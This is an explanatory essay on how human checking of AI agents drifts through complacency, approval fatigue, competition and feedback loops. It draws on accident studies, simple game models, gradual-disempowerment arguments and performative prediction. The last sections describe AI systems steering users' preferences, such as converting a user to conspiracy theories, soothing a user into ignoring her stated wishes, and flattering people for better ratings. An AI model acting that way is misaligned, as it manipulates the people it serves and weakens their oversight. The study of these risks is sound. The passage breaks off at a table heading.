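# How goals and practices drift when people work with AI: feedback loops, fatigue and competition

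## What drift is and how a feedback loop produces it

Drift is a move away from a stated baseline in steps too small to prompt a decision, and it often goes unnoticed. The baseline is an earlier practice, judgement or written commitment. When people work with AI systems, drift can change how carefully they check the output, which skills they keep and which goals their organisation pursues in practice. Much of this drift comes from a feedback loop in which an AI system changes what people do, and their actions then change the system, its settings or the rules for its use. Research on these loops borrows heavily from older studies of automated factories and of accidents in large organisations.

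In January, an imaginary software team starts using an AI agent, which is a system that uses tools to take actions such as running commands or sending messages. Before each action, the agent shows a permission prompt asking a person to approve it. At first the developers read every prompt, check the command, open the file it will change, and occasionally refuse. A year later they approve nearly every prompt without reading it, although nobody proposed this change at any meeting.

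### The loop, step by step

In the first weeks, most of what the agent proposes is right and its mistakes are small, so the developers rarely find that a prompt needed careful reading, and they begin to skim. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others read less when they were in a hurry or the task mattered little. Researchers on human error call this automation complacency, reduced checking of an automated system that has usually been right. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write, defend and test software, earlier research found it in experts as well as novices, and it resists training and instruction.

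Skimming seldom feels like neglect, because something else has taken the place of reading. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and who assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of single functions. By April the imaginary team does both. Sheer volume adds approval fatigue, the decline in attention to each request when a person must approve many. (Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of permission prompts, by an Anthropic figure that tianpan.co (2026) repeats, though an approval rate cannot separate tired users from an agent that mostly deserves its approvals.)

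In May the team lead sees that the agent spends hours waiting for clicks, and switches routine commands to automatic approval. Many real users go further. *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper on limiting the damage that agents do to stored files, reports that frequent prompts drive people to approve everything automatically, which users call "YOLO mode". *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a general progression in which a person first approves each action, later watches a stream of actions, and finally just receives a summary afterward. Where the machine works in seconds, waiting for approval slows the work down, and sooner or later someone removes that step.

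Managers then notice the faster deliveries and base the next quarter's deadlines on them, which turns the lapse into a feedback loop. In March, an uneasy developer could have gone back to reading everything and put up with some boredom, but by August doing so would mean missing a deadline, because the schedule no longer leaves time for reading.

Permissions also stay in force after the conditions that justified them have changed, and nobody renews or narrows them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, calls this the overextension of delegated authority. The team lead allowed automatic approval while the agent was working on a test copy of the customer database. By October the agent is working on the real database under the same permission. In November a new developer joins, watches her colleagues, and learns that approving the agent's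 work without reading it is part of the job. She never saw the earlier practice, so she doesn't notice that anything has changed.

Each step can be small. If the team reads a tenth fewer of the prompts each fortnight than in the one before, the change from one fortnight to the next is always slight, but after a year the team reads only about 6% as many as it did in January (0.9^26 ≈ 0.065). A visible failure can interrupt the drift. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed had caught an AI system citing an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it". The interviews did not establish whether such renewed attention lasts.

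The AI system can also change, if its makers train it on what users accept. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might happen in radiology. Junior doctors learn from images that an AI system has annotated, senior doctors lose unaided skill through disuse, physicians confirm the system's suggestions, and the system is trained on those confirmations. The scenario is hypothetical and includes no measurements, but the formal point behind it is sound and applies even to an AI system that never learns after release. The usual mathematical model of decision-making assumes a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a) that state s′ follows when the system takes action a in state s. Once people adapt to the system, that probability depends on the system's policy π, its way of choosing actions, so P_π(s′ | s, a) ≠ P(s′ | s, a).

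For the software team, let s be a healthy database and a be a careless command to delete part of it. In January a developer would probably catch the command and the database would survive, but in December it probably would not. The agent's mistakes have become more dangerous, even though the agent may be the same and make them at the same rate. A safety test done in January, when developers were attentive, would underestimate the risk in December.

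### Practices, goals and values

The team has undergone at least practice drift, which is a change in how people do their work, such as how often they check AI output. Goal drift is a change in what a person or organisation actually pursues, regardless of their stated goals. Value erosion happens when a value that people still profess gradually counts for less in their decisions.

One kind of drift can happen without the others. The team may read far less and still want, as it did in January, software that does not lose customers' data. Its developers would still stop work over a bad deletion. In that case, the team's practice has drifted but its goal has not. Or the developers may keep reading every prompt but start asking whether the action will delay the release instead of whether it is safe. Counting the prompts they read would not reveal that change.

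Value erosion is harder to spot because the stated values stay the same. The team's handbook says that nobody ships code they do not understand, and everyone still agrees with it, but each month people break the rule a little more often to meet the release date. Value erosion can happen without goal drift, since a team can keep pursuing reliable software while giving less and less weight to, say, its customers' privacy. The best evidence for both is what people give up when two aims conflict, because weeks without such conflicts reveal very little.

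Psychologists have categorised drift somewhat differently. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) defines drift as a gradual, often unnoticed shift from a baseline "towards a state that the system would not typically reach on its own". Cognitive drift is a gradual and systematic change in people's beliefs, interpretive frames, perceptions of reality or the confidence they require before accepting something. Behavioural drift is the matching change in how people judge and decide, and in how and when they interact with AI and with one another. It includes practice drift (how much people delegate and how often they verify) but also covers behaviour outside AI sessions. The paper gives the example of a person who begins by exploring arguments with an AI system and ends up sharing AI-supported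 political claims in public without verifying them.

In the software team, the cognitive drift is in the meaning of "safe to approve", which in January meant that the reviewer had read the change and by December meant only that the tests had passed. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues treat behavioural drift as a result of cognitive drift, but the order could easily be the reverse. Hurried people might stop reading first and only later come to believe that reading was unnecessary.

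They also separate three levels. At the micro level, a single person interacts with an AI system over a long period. At the meso level, the effects spread through families, friends and organisations. They can reach people who don't use AI at all, because someone who has come to accept weaker evidence brings that standard into conversations with others. The new developer in November is an example of this level. At the macro level, whole populations come to accept weaker verification as normal, which can happen even if direct harm is rare. This framework for research rests on assumptions about human cognition that its proposers call conjectures. Researchers can use it to decide where to look for drift, but it doesn't estimate how much drift there is.

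### Older accounts of the same process

Concern about how well people supervise machines predates AI agents by decades. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discussed industrial plant operators who were left to watch automatic controls and take over in an emergency. Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, and that operators will not monitor a control system well if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Managers tried to force operators to pay attention by making them keep a log, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". People can also click an approval button without noticing what they are approving.

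Her other concern was deskilling, the loss of the ability to do or judge a task unaided after leaving it to a machine. Manual skill decays without use, and so does the knowledge needed to diagnose an unusual fault. The first supervisors of an automated plant relied on their experience of running it by hand, which their successors could not be expected to have. Ironically, the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may therefore need the most operator training. The software team has both problems, since the developers who wrote code by hand last year are getting out of practice and the new developer may never build that skill.

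Bainbridge explains why a single supervisor stops noticing. The sociologist Diane Vaughan gives the standard account of why a whole organisation of competent people can notice a danger and carry on. She calls this normalization of deviance, defined in the wording quoted by Flight Safety Australia (2017) as "the gradual process through which unacceptable practice or standards become acceptable". People come to see a departure from a safety standard as normal because nothing bad has followed.

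Her case was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings meant to seal it. Engineers had seen erosion of the O-rings on earlier flights. Each time, they examined the damage, made a repair and judged the next flight safe, and the next flight returned safely. Vaughan writes in *System Effects* that an alarming flight would be followed by one with less damage or none, which seemed to prove that the fix had worked. In time, erosion became so frequent that it was taken as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted. The standard for each review was what the previous review had accepted. The temperature on the morning of the launch was 36°F, and the engineers had advised against launching below 53°F.

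Vaughan had gone looking for misconduct. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that she found in the archives that NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and consistently followed it. But NASA's idea of "acceptable risk" had changed, and so had the aim behind it. Budget and political pressure had turned a technical culture into what Vaughan calls a culture of production, in which cost and schedule counted alongside engineering. Staff took their obedience to the rules as proof that they had done everything possible for safety, so the agency's goals drifted while people broke hardly any rules. The same thing happened again before 2003, when a piece of falling foam caused the loss of the shuttle Columbia. NASA had seen that fault many times too, and had come to accept it.

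Willison (2025), discussing an essay by Johann Rehberger, applies the idea to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. He wonders whether anyone will care about the risk before the first loss that makes headlines. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that the companies building AI are subject to the same forces as NASA.

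A second account of drift starts from the accident of April 14, 1994, when two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Investigators spent almost two years on the case and found no culprit. In *Friendly Fire*, Snook explains the accident by practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Jens Rasmussen's earlier model stressed pressure towards speed and low cost. According to Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift*, Snook looked instead inside the organisation, where the rules describe one job and people do another.

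The difference between Vaughan and Snook affects whether an audit detects the drift. In Snook's case, the software team's written policy would still require someone to read every action, but nobody would do it. An auditor who compared conduct with policy would quickly find the gap. The same auditor would report full compliance in Vaughan's case, where the team loosens the policy a little each quarter and always obeys it.

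### Telling drift from sensible adaptation

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues are right to insist that drift is not inherently harmful. If an agent is good, for example, it would be foolish to keep reading its every action forever. Three questions help distinguish harmful drift from people sensibly learning what a tool can do: did anyone notice the change, did evidence about the system justify it, and would the people responsible endorse it if they saw its full extent?

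Whether people noticed a change is the easiest test of drift to apply, but the least decisive. Some of the people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed had deliberately cut back their checking on low-priority work. One said that on a busy day they might not even realise they were checking less. Another was fully aware of it, but thought it was bad and called it a problem of discipline, so noticing the change did not mean they could defend it.

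Suppose someone has inspected n actions and found none harmful. The highest rate of harm p that would still leave a 5% chance of finding none satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which makes p roughly 3/n. Challenger was lost after 24 launches without a failure, and by this measure 24 safe flights are compatible with a loss rate of about 12%, or one flight in eight or nine. Barkett and colleagues call the inference from no disaster to safety logically invalid. That is a little too strong, since a clean record is evidence of safety, but it is much weaker evidence than people feel it is, and it applies only to the same system doing similar work. The formula also counts only actions that somebody inspected. Once the team stops inspecting, n stops growing, except for errors that are obvious without inspection, while the developers' confidence keeps rising with every week in which they notice no problem.

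People can also start relying on AI less without enough evidence to justify the change. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, a synthesis of research across several professions, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) point out that people abandon accurate systems after seeing a single error.

The question about endorsement has people compare December with January because each small step looks fine beside the one before it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI systems, uses a similar test for values. Its guidelines for classifying conversations cover users who come back to report that values they had adopted "didn't sit right" and who trace this to the AI's influence, but not users who are only morally confused.

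However, people whose standards have moved may look back over the whole change and endorse it by their new standards. Vaughan writes that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem and its history, and accepted it anyway because by then they defined the risk differently. So people's endorsement of a change is useful only if they also see the reasons for the original baseline and the evidence holds up without their endorsement.

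Now imagine another team that uses the same agent and, by the following January, also approves most actions unread. In March its developers had inspected 200 routine actions in full and found none harmful, which meant that the true rate of harmful actions was probably below 1.5%. They judged this rate tolerable for changes they could undo but not for anything touching customer data. They wrote down the new rule with their reasons and agreed to repeat the inspection whenever the agent's maker updated the model. The two teams' approval logs might look much the same, but the second team adapted, whereas the first drifted. The first team's agent could be just as reliable, but in that case its developers were lucky, and they have no way of finding out if an update makes the agent less reliable.

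## Models of how workload and competition wear down checking

The imaginary software team's habits could have shifted either way in any week, but over the year the changes added up in one direction. Jens Rasmussen, who had studied industrial risk for decades, gave the best-known explanation of this kind of drift in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997).

### Rasmussen's boundaries

Rasmussen points out that instructions never settle every detail of a job, which leaves workers free to try different ways of doing it. He compares their small experiments to the random movements of molecules in a gas. Three boundaries limit these experiments. Work that costs too much bankrupts the firm, work that takes too much effort exhausts the people doing it, and work that crosses the boundary of acceptable performance may lead to an accident.

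In this search, workers discover which ways of working are easier, and managers reward the cheaper ones. Even when nobody wants less safety, these two pressures push work away from exhaustion and bankruptcy, which people notice quickly, and so towards the safety boundary, which they usually can't see.

Rasmussen gives no equations, but a simple random walk shows how long the effect of a steady pressure to check less could go unnoticed. Suppose a team's amount of checking changes at random by about σ each week, and pressure also lowers it by a much smaller amount b. After n weeks, pressure has lowered it by nb, while the random changes, which partly cancel out, have moved it by about σ√n. The two are equal when n = (σ/b)². If b is a tenth of σ, that takes 100 weeks, so for nearly two years the team could mistake the trend for ordinary variation.

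The boundary is hard to see partly because engineers build in several defences, so when one lapses, the others still hold and nothing visible happens. How much one person can safely skip depends on what everyone else has already skipped. A developer may skim the agent's code because the tests will catch any mistake, while a colleague trims the tests because developers read the code. Rasmussen found this pattern in the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. People in separate departments had each been saving money or time on matters such as loading, passenger numbers and docking, and none of them could see how their decisions combined.

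A safety campaign can push the other way, but Rasmussen warns that it works only while it continues. A wider safety margin may not last either, because people adapt to it and use it up. He puts more hope in showing workers where the boundary is and letting them practise near it.

### Drift into failure, and the problem of hindsight

Sidney Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* describes how Rasmussen's migration unfolds over time, a process Dekker calls drift into failure. In 2000 an Alaska Airlines MD-80 crashed into the Pacific after a screw mechanism that moves part of its tail had worn out. In the 1960s the manufacturer had recommended greasing the mechanism on this family of aircraft every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval grew to 700 hours by 1985, 1,000 by 1987, 1,200 by 1991 and 1,600 by 1994. In 1996 a new schedule set it at eight months, which for Alaska came to about 2,550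 hours. Each extension looked modest compared with the previous interval, but together they multiplied the interval by about eight.

The interval for a separate inspection, which measured wear in the mechanism, also grew, from 2,500 hours to about 9,550. Dekker found that these extensions broke no rules and that the regulator agreed to them. Mechanics did not have to record the wear they measured, so the airline had no series of measurements that could reveal a trend. He calls the underlying problem a feedback imbalance. Managers can count the hours they save by postponing maintenance, but they have no comparable figure for the safety they lose, and after each safe landing it seems that they have lost none.

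Histories like this start from an accident and work backwards. Wiig et al. (2024), in *How Harnessing Patient Voice Can Identify Drift towards Boundaries of Acceptable Performance*, call it a "seemingly universal truth" that people identify early warning signals after a major accident. The safety researchers Reiman and Rollenhagen add that an accident can contradict an accepted theory of safety only until somebody explains, in hindsight, how it fits the theory. Accidents are especially easy to explain as drift, because almost every organisation has relaxed something in the years before an accident, but so have many organisations that never had one. Airlines also lengthen maintenance intervals because experience shows that the original ones were too cautious, and nobody writes case studies of the extensions that turned out to be right.

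Dekker acknowledges that the holes in an organisation's defences are easy to find "once the rubble is strewn before one's feet". *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents* (Dekker, 2002) focuses on how people's assessments made sense to them at the time. This helps guard against unfair blame, but Dekker still does not compare the crash with the record of airlines that lengthened their intervals and kept flying safely. His own case is also less clear-cut than the lengthening intervals suggest. The screw recovered from the sea showed no sign of adequate greasing even at the last scheduled date, and may have gone more than 5,000 hours without it. The crash may therefore owe as much to mechanics greasing the screw badly or not at all as to the official schedule.

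### A checker who learns from clean checks

A small invented example avoids hindsight by fixing the error rate and the time needed for checks and repairs in advance. A developer decides whether to check each of an agent's actions. A check takes her 1 minute, and repairing an error she missed takes 60. She starts with an estimate that 1 action in 20 contains an error, and after n checks without finding one she lowers the estimate to 1/(20 + n). This is a reasonable way to learn, since it follows Bayes' rule if her first estimate carries as much weight as 20 past actions with one error among them.

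After n clean checks, checking the next action takes her 1 minute and saves her 60/(20 + n) minutes on average. The average saving starts at 3 minutes and falls to 1 minute after 40 clean checks. Checking then saves no more time than it takes, so she stops.

If the true error rate is 1 in 100, the chance of 40 clean checks in a row is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so about two in three developers would reach the stopping point without seeing an error. Stopping would also be the right decision for them, because they would lose only 0.6 minutes on average per unchecked action.

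Her organisation, however, loses 600 minutes for every missed error, including her repair time, other people's repairs and lost customers. It therefore loses an average of 6 minutes per unchecked action, six times as long as a check takes. Over the next 1,000 actions, the developer saves 1,000 minutes of checking and spends 600 on repairs, while the organisation loses 6,000. If the organisation made the decision itself, with the same starting estimate, it would stop checking only after 580 consecutive clean checks, which happens about 0.3% of the time at this error rate. The developer reads the evidence correctly but stops sooner because she loses less from each missed error.

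She can also stop checking too early for her own good. At a true error rate of 1 in 30, each unchecked action loses her 2 minutes on average, so she ought to keep checking, but she will still see 40 clean checks in a row about 26% of the time. Once she stops, her estimate stays at 1 in 60, however later updates change the agent. A missed error eventually takes an hour of her time, but it may surface months later as an unexplained fault, and the example assumes she never connects it with the action she let through. A more far-sighted developer would continue past 40, since each check also gives her information for later decisions, but she would still consider only the hour she loses to a missed error, not the ten hours the organisation loses.

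*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes a similar process in which the AI system only gives advice. The system gains influence as fast as its user stops second-guessing it, and its own answers drive how fast that happens. A safety test done before release therefore goes out of date, as it would for the software team.

In the example, fatigue makes each check feel like more effort. If a check feels like c minutes of work instead of 1, the developer stops after 60/c − 20 clean checks.

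| Cost of a check to the developer | Clean checks before she stops | Chance of such a run at a true error rate of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 40 | 67% |
| 1.5 minutes | 20 | 82% |
| 2 minutes | 10 | 90% |
| 3 minutes | 0 | She never starts |

A doubling of the effort brings the stopping point forward by three quarters, although the agent is no more reliable than before. Even at 3 minutes a check would still be worthwhile for the organisation, which stands to lose 6. Tiredness may make the checks worse as well. If the developer overlooks half of the errors in front of her, 40 apparently clean checks in a row become more likely, at 82% instead of 67%, and she grows confident for the wrong reason. (Later sections turn to how far real people's checking falls.)

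### When competitors also skip checks

The organisation could try to fix this by giving its developers more time or by holding them responsible for more of the damage, but competition may make that expensive. Imagine two firms that sell similar software written by AI agents. Each earns 10 a month before the costs and gains described here. Checking costs a firm 2. If only one firm skips it, that firm delivers sooner and takes business worth 3 from the other. Any firm that skips checking also loses an average of *a* to errors. If *a* is 4, the monthly profits are as follows, with firm A's first in each cell.

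| | Firm B checks | Firm B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A checks** | 8, 8 | 5, 9 |
| **Firm A skips** | 9, 5 | 6, 6 |

The two firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 1 more by skipping the check, whatever the other does, so both skip and earn 6. If both had checked, each would have earned 8.

The firms face a prisoner's dilemma when a, the part of the damage that falls on the firm itself, is between 2 and 5. Skipping saves the 2 that checking costs and shifts 3 of business in the firm's favour, so each firm skips if a is below 5. If both skip, they end up worse off than if both had checked only when a is above 2. Between 2 and 5, they might therefore welcome a rule that bound them both. Below 2, they are happy to skip, which is harmless if a includes all the damage but dangerous if most of it falls on other people.

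Lending before the financial crisis of 2008 came close to that dangerous case. Dekker (2013) describes in *Drifting into failure* how banks earned commissions and fees on loans that they packaged and sold on. They kept no liability for the loans, so they had a financial incentive to care more about volume than quality. Many judged the packages with the Gaussian copula, a formula that reduced the links between thousands of loans to a single number, and stopped looking at the loans themselves. Firms that refused to use the formula risked falling behind competitors.

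If courts hold a firm liable for the harm it causes to others and *a* rises above 5, checking becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. An insurer can have the same effect by charging more to firms that skip checking, provided it can tell which ones do. But insurers also face competition, and in Rasmussen's analysis of shipping accidents, the depressed market of the 1980s left the underwriters "neutralised by competition", along with the national administrations that were supposed to supervise the ships.

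Customers can reverse this more directly if they can see which firms check and care about it. The business worth 3 then moves to the firm that checks. With a still at 4, a firm that skips alone earns 3 and a firm that checks alone earns 11, so both check. Both would check even if a were zero and checking achieved nothing, so competition can also produce too much checking. Visibility is the harder condition to meet, because software buyers can see the price and delivery date but seldom how carefully anyone read the code.

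Firms that compete month after month have another way to keep checking, since each can check for as long as the other does and stop for good if the other lapses. A firm that lapses gains 1 a month until its rival notices, and then loses 2 a month compared with continued checking. Let δ be the weight it gives to next month's profit relative to this month's. If the rival takes k months to notice, lapsing doesn't pay as long as δᵏ is at least 1/3. With δ at 0.9, the arrangement holds if the rival notices within ten months. The rival would notice an open decision to stop checking much sooner than that, but it might not notice a decline of a few per cent a month so quickly.

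Even then, repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If two firms both skip checks and each expects the other to keep skipping them, neither has a reason to change. Trivedi and colleagues stress that most coordination problems have several such stable outcomes, some much worse than others, and that small details of how an AI system enters a market may determine which one follows. Leaving a bad outcome can be difficult once habits and infrastructure have developed around it.

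### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) extend the argument about competition from firms to whole societies. They call the danger gradual disempowerment.

1. Economies, governments and cultures at present serve human interests tolerably well.
2. They do so in large part because they depend on people, as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, voters and audiences.
3. AI systems will come to do most of this work better or more cheaply, and firms and states that keep people in those roles will lose ground to those that don't.
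4. As the need for people shrinks, so does the pressure to serve them, and a loss of influence in one area makes it harder to defend the others. People with less economic weight, for example, have less hold over their governments.
5. The process could therefore leave people permanently "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", with no sudden leap in AI ability and no coordinated seizure of power.

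*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes, disputes the economic part of this argument. It argues that even if people stop earning wages, some will still own capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, and if they do earn something, governments can tax it. Defenders of the argument reply that property and taxation depend on a state that enforces them. A worker who loses her savings can keep working, but a pensioner who loses her pension may have nothing, and nearly everyone would be in the pensioner's position. This shows that people would be more vulnerable, but not why the state would act against them.

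The notes also raise what seems to be the most serious difficulty, the step from most people losing influence to everyone losing it. Even if ordinary citizens lose their influence, a few dozen leaders of states and AI companies would keep theirs and have truthful AI advisers to warn them of trouble. They are few enough to bargain, and they meet repeatedly, as in the two firms' monthly game. On this view, the likely result is an extreme concentration of power in human hands. The guess in the notes is that the disempowerment of everyone, with AI systems doing what their makers intend, is ten times less likely than either this concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend.

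Defenders answer that the people at the top often serve the institution more than they direct it. Much of British government is carried out in the King's name, but very little of it because he wishes it, and an AI system that faithfully served a ministry might treat the minister in the same way. The example also weakens their case, because people noticed when English kings lost power. Charles I fought a war over it and was beheaded. The two sides also disagree about whether bargaining gets easier or harder when every party has a brilliant adviser, and neither has much evidence.

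In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They point out that one group can have control while another has lost it, so most of humanity could lose control while a few people kept it. People could also lose control without any AI system gaining it. This definition settles part of the dispute, because it makes concentrated power a counterexample only to the claim that everyone loses control.

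Critics also ask why people could not deal with the problem as it emerges, since a gradual process gives warning. They add that it may be a mistake to resist handing decisions to AI systems that really are more competent and better motivated than people. Both points have merit, and the second raises the distinction between drift and sensible adaptation on a larger scale. But both assume that people could take the decisions back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation can keep the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off and still be unable to do so, because it has no other way to get the work done. The paper argues that what matters is whether delegation "remains reversible in practice". Independent fallback systems and retained human expertise can keep it reversible, but they cost money, and a competitor may do without them.

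Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. They depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas people usually interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. Resistance could slow the process, reverse it or split it, so that some countries hand over far more to AI than others. Rasmussen's model does include counter-pressure, though he doubted that it would last. The objection is fair when applied to predictions but weaker when applied to warnings, since people usually have to hear about a danger before they oppose it. A change made of many small, reasonable steps also gives people few occasions to resist.

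### What the models can and cannot establish

The checking example shows that a person can read the evidence correctly, act sensibly in her own interest and still stop checking too soon for her employer. This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If a check costs c and a missed error costs L, checking stops being worthwhile after L/c − 20 clean checks, so whoever has less to lose from a missed error stops sooner. But the figure of 40 comes entirely from invented costs and an invented starting estimate. To get a figure for a real team, a manager would have to measure these and find out whether people learn from clean checks in roughly the way the example assumes. Real developers might get bored and stop after five clean checks, or keep checking for years after one bad experience.

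The two-firm game likewise shows which quantities matter, such as the share of damage a firm bears and the time a rival takes to notice a lapse, but it can't give their values in any real market.

Rasmussen's boundary has no units. A team that has had an accident must have crossed it, and a team that hasn't may be approaching it, so almost anything a single team does is consistent with the model. Comparing teams does test the model, because checking should fall faster where deadlines are tighter, other things being equal. Researchers can't test gradual disempowerment this way, because there is only one world economy, but they can test parts of the argument on a smaller scale, for instance by asking organisations that have handed a task to AI to do it without AI for a week.

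## Models of AI systems that learn from the people they influence

In the checking example, the developer adapted to the agent, but the agent never changed. Many AI systems do change, because their makers retrain them on data from users who have already adapted to an earlier version. The mathematics of this feedback loop is fairly well developed for systems that predict what people will do. It is less settled for systems that try to give people what they want, because those wants can change too, and someone then has to decide which wants count.

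### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank's model estimates that a loan applicant will probably default, so the bank charges her a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay and a default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative because they influence the outcome they predict. A prediction can also make itself wrong, as when a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear and drivers fill it.

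Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also titled *Performative Prediction*, trace the worry back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any influential economic forecast would invalidate itself. But in the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that at least one possible forecast would come true even if published, as long as the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

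Finding that forecast is another matter. In practice, companies release a model, collect new data, retrain the model and release it again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this cycle settles on a single model if ε < γ/β, where:

- ε, the sensitivity, measures how strongly the data respond to the model. If two versions differ by a distance d in their parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the data that people produce under them differ by at most εd.
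- β measures how strongly training responds to the data. If a data point moves by d, the slope of the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) changes by at most βd.
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. When γ is large, a small change in the data shifts the best model only slightly.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the final model by at most εβ/γ. If ε is less than γ/β, this factor is below 1, so the distance shrinks towards zero. If ε is γ/β or more, retraining may never settle on a final model.

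Suppose the maker of the software team's agent trains a model to predict how many actions an average developer will approve unread each day, and the agent puts that many prompts behind a single "approve all" button. Developers approve 10 actions a day unread without the button, and 10 plus ε times the prediction with it. The maker measures error by the squared difference between prediction and behaviour, for which γ and β are equal, so retraining settles if ε is below 1.

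Let ε be 0.5. The first model, which learned from developers without the button, predicts 10. Developers respond by approving 15, so the next model predicts 15, and they approve 17.5. The predictions then rise to 17.5 and 18.75 and settle at 20. For ε below 1, they settle at 10/(1 − ε), so a somewhat stronger response can raise the final prediction a great deal. At 0.8 they settle at 50, and at 0.9 they settle at 100. With ε at 1.1 they run 10, 21, 33.1, 46.4 and would keep growing if the number of prompts were unlimited.

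At 20 the model predicts the average perfectly, although developers now approve twice as many actions unread as they would have without it. A maker who monitored only accuracy would see steady improvement and miss the drift. The first three models are wrong by 5, 2.5 and 1.25, so the error halves with each release while behaviour moves further from where it started. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, because "what we hear doesn't challenge our beliefs". To notice the drift, somebody would have to know the original figure of 10, which no longer appears in the data.

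### Learning and steering

A model can predict well by learning, which means fitting people's behaviour as it is, or by what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering, which means moving behaviour to where it is easier to predict. An example from Perdomo and colleagues, with numbers added, shows the difference. An event has a 60% chance of happening if the model predicts 50%, and each further percentage point in the prediction raises the true chance by 0.3 points. Repeated retraining settles at a prediction of 64.3%, which matches the true chance. But a prediction of 75% has a lower average squared error, 0.225 instead of 0.230, even though it raises the true chance to only 67.5%. The error is lower because the exaggerated prediction moves the true chance further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

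Ordinary retraining would not find the 75%, because it treats the current data as fixed. A company that tried different predictions and kept whichever had the lowest error after release could find it without intending to steer anyone.

A model's influence on people can be desirable. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes American school districts that predict which students may fail to graduate so that they can help those students. The better the help works, the more of those predictions turn out wrong.

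The basic framework also has no memory, since it assumes people respond to each model as if it were the first one released. In the framework, if the maker removed the button, developers would immediately go back to approving 10 actions unread. This leaves out much of what makes drift hard to reverse, such as lost skill and new colleagues who never saw the old practice. Researchers have built versions with memory, but the simple condition on ε does not carry over to them unchanged.

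Even when feedback is too strong for ordinary retraining to settle on one model, a developer can find a stable mixture, a set of models from which the developer releases one at random. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) cites a proof by Farina and Perdomo that certain learning methods approach such a mixture however people respond. Stability here only means that no single model would do better on the data that results from using the mixture, and people may still have changed by any amount.

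### Whose preferences should count

The button's maker had a fixed goal, which was to predict a number. Suppose instead that a system's goal is to satisfy people's preferences, and that its actions change those preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's scores for the system's actions depend on the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state.

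In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who does not want to see them. He would score the first one −100 by his present preferences, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one +100. If the system adds up the scores Bob would give at each moment, the total is zero after two steps and +100 after three, so any such system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

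A system that served only Bob's earlier preferences would protect him here. But if he already believed in conspiracies when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him believing in them, and would pull him back if he later changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Serving earlier preferences can also involve harmful influence. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would come to hate the life. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep encouraging him long after he wanted to stop.

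Counting only later preferences is riskier still, because it permits anything that leaves the person pleased in the end. Alice, who has health problems, asks her assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her eventual satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries raises satisfaction more than nagging does. Alice ends up eating fast food and is truly content, though her earlier self would be horrified. Chat assistants come close to this case when their makers train them on ratings that people give after reading an answer, since flattery can raise the rating. (OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 because it flattered users, a case that a later section describes.)

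Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers in all. The other five try to avoid a straight choice between earlier and later selves.

| Whose preferences count | Attraction | Cost |
|---|---|---|
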